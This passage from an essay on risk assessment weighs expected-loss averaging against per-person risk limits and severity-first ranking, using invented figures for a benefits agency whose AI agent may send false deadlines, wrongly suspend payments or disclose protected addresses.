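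The same thing happens to the 0.0004 deaths a year from violation B. Spread over all 200,000 cases, the risk is 1 in 500 million for each claimant, which sounds negligible. Spread over the 400 claimants with protected addresses, it is 1 in a million. But in the event tree only 1 in 100 letters would reach somebody dangerous, so nearly all the risk falls on about four women, each with a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. British nuclear regulators would call a risk at that level unacceptable.

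Defenders of averages answer that everyone gains in the long run from institutions that minimise total harm, and that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over every road and power station. Regulators have partly met the objection by limiting the risk to each individual as well as the total. American oil and gas facilities also face stricter limits where vulnerable people gather, as in schools, hospitals and prisons. Hansson accepts exposing someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The four women do not appear to gain anything from having an AI agent read their files. The agency should calculate the risk to them rather than to the average claimant, and offer them a human caseworker.

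The sum can also depend mostly on the disasters that people know least about. Suppose a faulty update could send all 400 protected addresses to the wrong people, at a cost the agency puts at £20 million. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is £200,000, about five times the loss from ordinary disclosures. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is £200. Nobody at the agency has evidence to choose between these two estimates. With advanced AI, people could use "very low" for both a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people. The first comes to 8,000 expected deaths and the second to eight.

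In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that "no big disaster yet" only slightly offsets the growth in risk as models become more capable. The arithmetic supports him, at least for short records. The chance of three years without a disaster is 97% if the yearly risk is 1% and 73% if it is 10%, so such a record barely helps to distinguish the two.

Leaving rare disasters out of the sum would be worse, however, because it treats their probability as zero, which is also a guess. Some decisions, such as hiding the 400 addresses from the agent, can be made without knowing the probability. Where no such safeguard exists, the assessor can show how the decision changes across the range of probabilities and leave the choice to whoever is accountable for it.

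### Gravest first

Human rights practice avoids much of this arithmetic because the United Nations principles put the gravest and least remediable impacts first. Likelihood still matters, but a grave impact doesn't move down the list simply because a milder one is more common. The drawback is that common minor wrongs are addressed later, even when they affect thousands of people.

The agency can see the cost by ranking its three violations both ways. The table uses the earlier invented prices and assumes 8,000 false deadlines, 100 wrongful suspensions and four disclosed addresses a year. Each safeguard costs £50,000.

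| Violation | Expected loss a year | Safeguard | Loss prevented | Order by total loss | Order by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false deadline | £800,000 | Software checks every date against the file | £800,000 | 1 | 3 |
| C: wrongful suspension | £80,000 | Caseworker reviews suspensions and catches 80% | £64,000 | 2 | 2 |
| B: disclosed address | £40,800, including £800 for deaths | Caseworkers handle the 400 protected files | £40,800 | 3 | 1 |

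If the agency ranked the risks by total loss, it would fix the false deadlines first and the suspensions next. It would never protect the addresses, however large its budget, because the safeguard costs more than the loss it prevents. If it ranked the risks by severity, it would protect the addresses first. Suspensions would come before deadlines because losing a month's income usually hurts more than receiving a false date and checking it. With only £50,000 to spend, the agency would leave the false deadlines unfixed under this second ranking, and another 8,000 people a year would receive one.

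Severity is the better guide to priority here, because the agency can write to people who received a false deadline and reopen their claims, but it can't take back a disclosed address. This argument weakens the longer the false deadlines go uncorrected. If one in 1,000 leads a claimant to give up and lose her home, eight people a year are evicted, and those evictions belong near the top of the list. The agency should therefore rank outcomes rather than violations, first by severity and then by frequency.

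A strict severity rule also needs a minimum level of risk below which it doesn't apply. Otherwise, a death expected once in a billion years would take priority over eight evictions every year. The nuclear regulators' lower limit, 1 in a million a year for the person most exposed, is a reasonable minimum. The risk to the four women is about 100 times higher, so the addresses still come first.

The conflict is sharpest when the safeguards compete for the same money or staff, but often they don't have to. The agency could move the 400 files to caseworkers and also stop the agent from writing deadlines. The second change would cost almost nothing, because the agency's ordinary benefits software already has the right date and can print it on the letter. With a caseworker reviewing suspensions, about 20 claimants a year would still wrongly lose a payment. A second reviewer who caught 80% of those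 errors would cost another £50,000 and save £12,800. Careful managers could disagree about whether a cost nearly four times the saving is grossly disproportionate. The manager who signs should record the ratio she accepted, so that the 20 claimants or their lawyers can ask her to justify it.
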